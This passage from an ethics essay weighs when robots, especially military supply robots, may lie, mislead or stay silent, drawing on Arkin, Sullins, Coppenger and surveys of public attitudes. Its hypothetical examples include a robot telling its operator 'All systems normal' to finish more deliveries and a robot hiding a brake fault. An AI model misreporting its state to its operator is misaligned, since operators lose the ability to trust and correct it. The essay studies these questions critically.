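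Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argued the opposite in *White Lies on Silver Tongues* (2017). They think robots living among people need to be able to deceive as well as detect deception, because much ordinary politeness depends on statements that aren't strictly true. They argue that a robot should be judged by its ulterior motive, meaning a goal that takes priority over the normal rules of conversation, rather than by whether each sentence is true.

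If the robot misleads the patrol to protect the battalion, its motive may be acceptable. If it tells the operator "All systems normal" so that it can complete more deliveries, its motive is bad. Judging the robot by its motive seems right in both cases, and it explains why a misleading truth can be as bad as a lie. A rule about motives may be the better moral theory, but a rule about false statements is easier to enforce because a robot's statements are easier to check than its goals.

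John Sullins approached the subject through virtue ethics, which concerns how people's actions shape their character. In a 2014 chapter on robotic and cyber warfare, he described information warfare as automating the human capacity for deceit. He asked how anyone could fight justly with systems built on conduct that would normally be unethical.

Using a supply robot to lie may corrupt the people around it, even if the robot itself has no character to corrupt. An officer who writes cover stories every day may come to find lying easy. Mattox shares this concern and warns that any permission to deceive is likely to spread to other questionable situations. A machine could spare soldiers from having to lie face to face, but the distance may also make lying easier, since the officer who wrote "south of the river" never sees the person who believes it.

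### Arkin's question about a right not to be deceived

In *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (Technology and Society, 2018), Arkin asks whether people have a fundamental right not to be lied to or deceived by robots. He notes that Kant's ethics would support such a right, but he thinks deception can sometimes benefit the person deceived, for example when a rescue robot calms someone who is panicking or a robot helps care for a patient with dementia. He leaves the question open and wants roboticists to discuss it before such robots are common.

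The answer depends on what the right would cover. If it ruled out all deception, it would forbid camouflage, which even Aquinas would probably allow. If it ruled out only lies, it would permit the true but misleading statement about the robot's last delivery. A workable version might forbid a robot to say anything intended to create a false belief, and leave camouflage to the law of war.

A right not to be deceived is also easier to respect than a right to be told the truth. The robot can avoid deceiving any of its five questioners by declining to answer, but it could not tell them all the truth without giving the battalion away. Perhaps the best argument for treating lies and silence differently is that everyone can have a claim not to be lied to, including people who have no claim to a secret.

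Supporters of military deception would answer that a person can lose this right, just as an armed soldier in battle loses his immunity from attack. It would be strange if the battalion could lawfully shoot the enemy officer but not mislead him. Kant would reply that killing an enemy does not stop the survivors from making peace, but lying to him might.

Arkin's other concern is that a capacity to deceive may spread beyond its intended use. He says his group intended its research for military use, but asks how anyone could ensure that it was used only there. His laboratory has also worked on moral standards for lethal military robots. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) write in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that the need for such standards extends well beyond war, to robots that care for children and the elderly. A contractor that had taught a supply robot to invent convincing stories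 could sell the same dialogue software for a hospital robot.

It may be too late to prevent this by keeping deception out of military robots, because the civilian models in *Trilemma* misled their colleagues without being told to lie. Still, a hospital robot that inherited a military robot's habit of refusing to discuss secrets would protect its patients' privacy, while one that inherited the habit of telling cover stories might lie to them about their treatment.

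### What people say when asked

In a survey by Tathagata Chakraborti and Subbarao Kambhampati, participants read about a search-and-rescue team and judged whether a member, human or robot, should mislead a teammate to get a better result. They generally favoured lying for the greater good if the teammate would not find out. They were much less supportive if the liar would be caught, unless the misled teammate was a robot.

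This gives some support to the consequentialist, but the approval depends on the lie staying hidden, which is a warning sign under Kant's publicity test. That condition also suggests that people might approve of a robot's lie when they imagine telling it but object when they discover they were the ones misled.

In 2024, Andres Rosero and colleagues published a study of 498 people in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*. Each participant read one of three stories based on Danaher's kinds of robot deception. In the first, a care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot secretly filmed people in a house. In the third, a robot working in a shop pretended to feel pain.

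Participants generally approved of the care robot's lie. They disapproved of the other two robots and judged the one that filmed people to be the most deceptive. They also often blamed someone other than that robot, such as its makers or owner.

People judged the cleaning robot, which hid that it was filming, more harshly than the care robot, which told an outright lie. So people don't always consider silence the lesser wrong. But the lie was meant to comfort a sick woman, while the secret filming invaded people's privacy. To isolate the effect of lying, researchers would have to keep the motive and the harm the same and change only whether the robot said something false.

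Neither survey used stories about war or enemies trying to kill anyone, so the results can't show what the public would think of a robot that lied to a patrol. They are more relevant to how a robot treats its own side, where a teammate or operator expects to be able to trust it.

### Where the moral line falls

One view holds that a military robot may stay silent but may not lie. Its supporters can point out that a robot often doesn't know who is asking, that other people may overhear a false answer, and that an investigator can check a false statement against the robot's records. Aquinas would add that lying misuses speech, whoever hears it. A robot that follows this rule will sometimes protect the battalion less well than one that lies, but it will never deliberately send a friendly driver or a farmer to the wrong place because it mistook him for an enemy.

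The other view, which Coppenger argues for in *Perfidy*, is that what matters is who is being deceived, not whether the deceiver conceals or signals. He draws on the theologian David Gushee, who used the example of Dietrich Bonhoeffer's resistance to the Nazis. Gushee holds that people owe each other candour under implicit covenants, and that no such covenant existed with the SS. On this view, the robot may lie to the officer, but it betrays its operator if it hides a brake fault, even if it never says anything false.

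The difference between silence and lying can't be the only one that matters, because a robot that keeps quiet about the brake fault also wrongs the operator, who depends on it for that information. But who is entitled to the information can't be all that matters either. The friendly soldier without clearance has no more right than the enemy officer to know where the battalion is, so if entitlement were the only question, the robot could lie to both of them.

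The robot may refuse to answer the soldier, but it should not lie to him, because he may act on what it says and has done nothing to lose the trust that people on the same side owe one another. It should not lie to the civilian on the road either, and it should warn him if silence would let him walk into danger. Lying might be no worse than silence only with the enemy officer. Even then, the army would need a reason to choose the lie, and it would remain responsible for what happened to anyone else who believed it.
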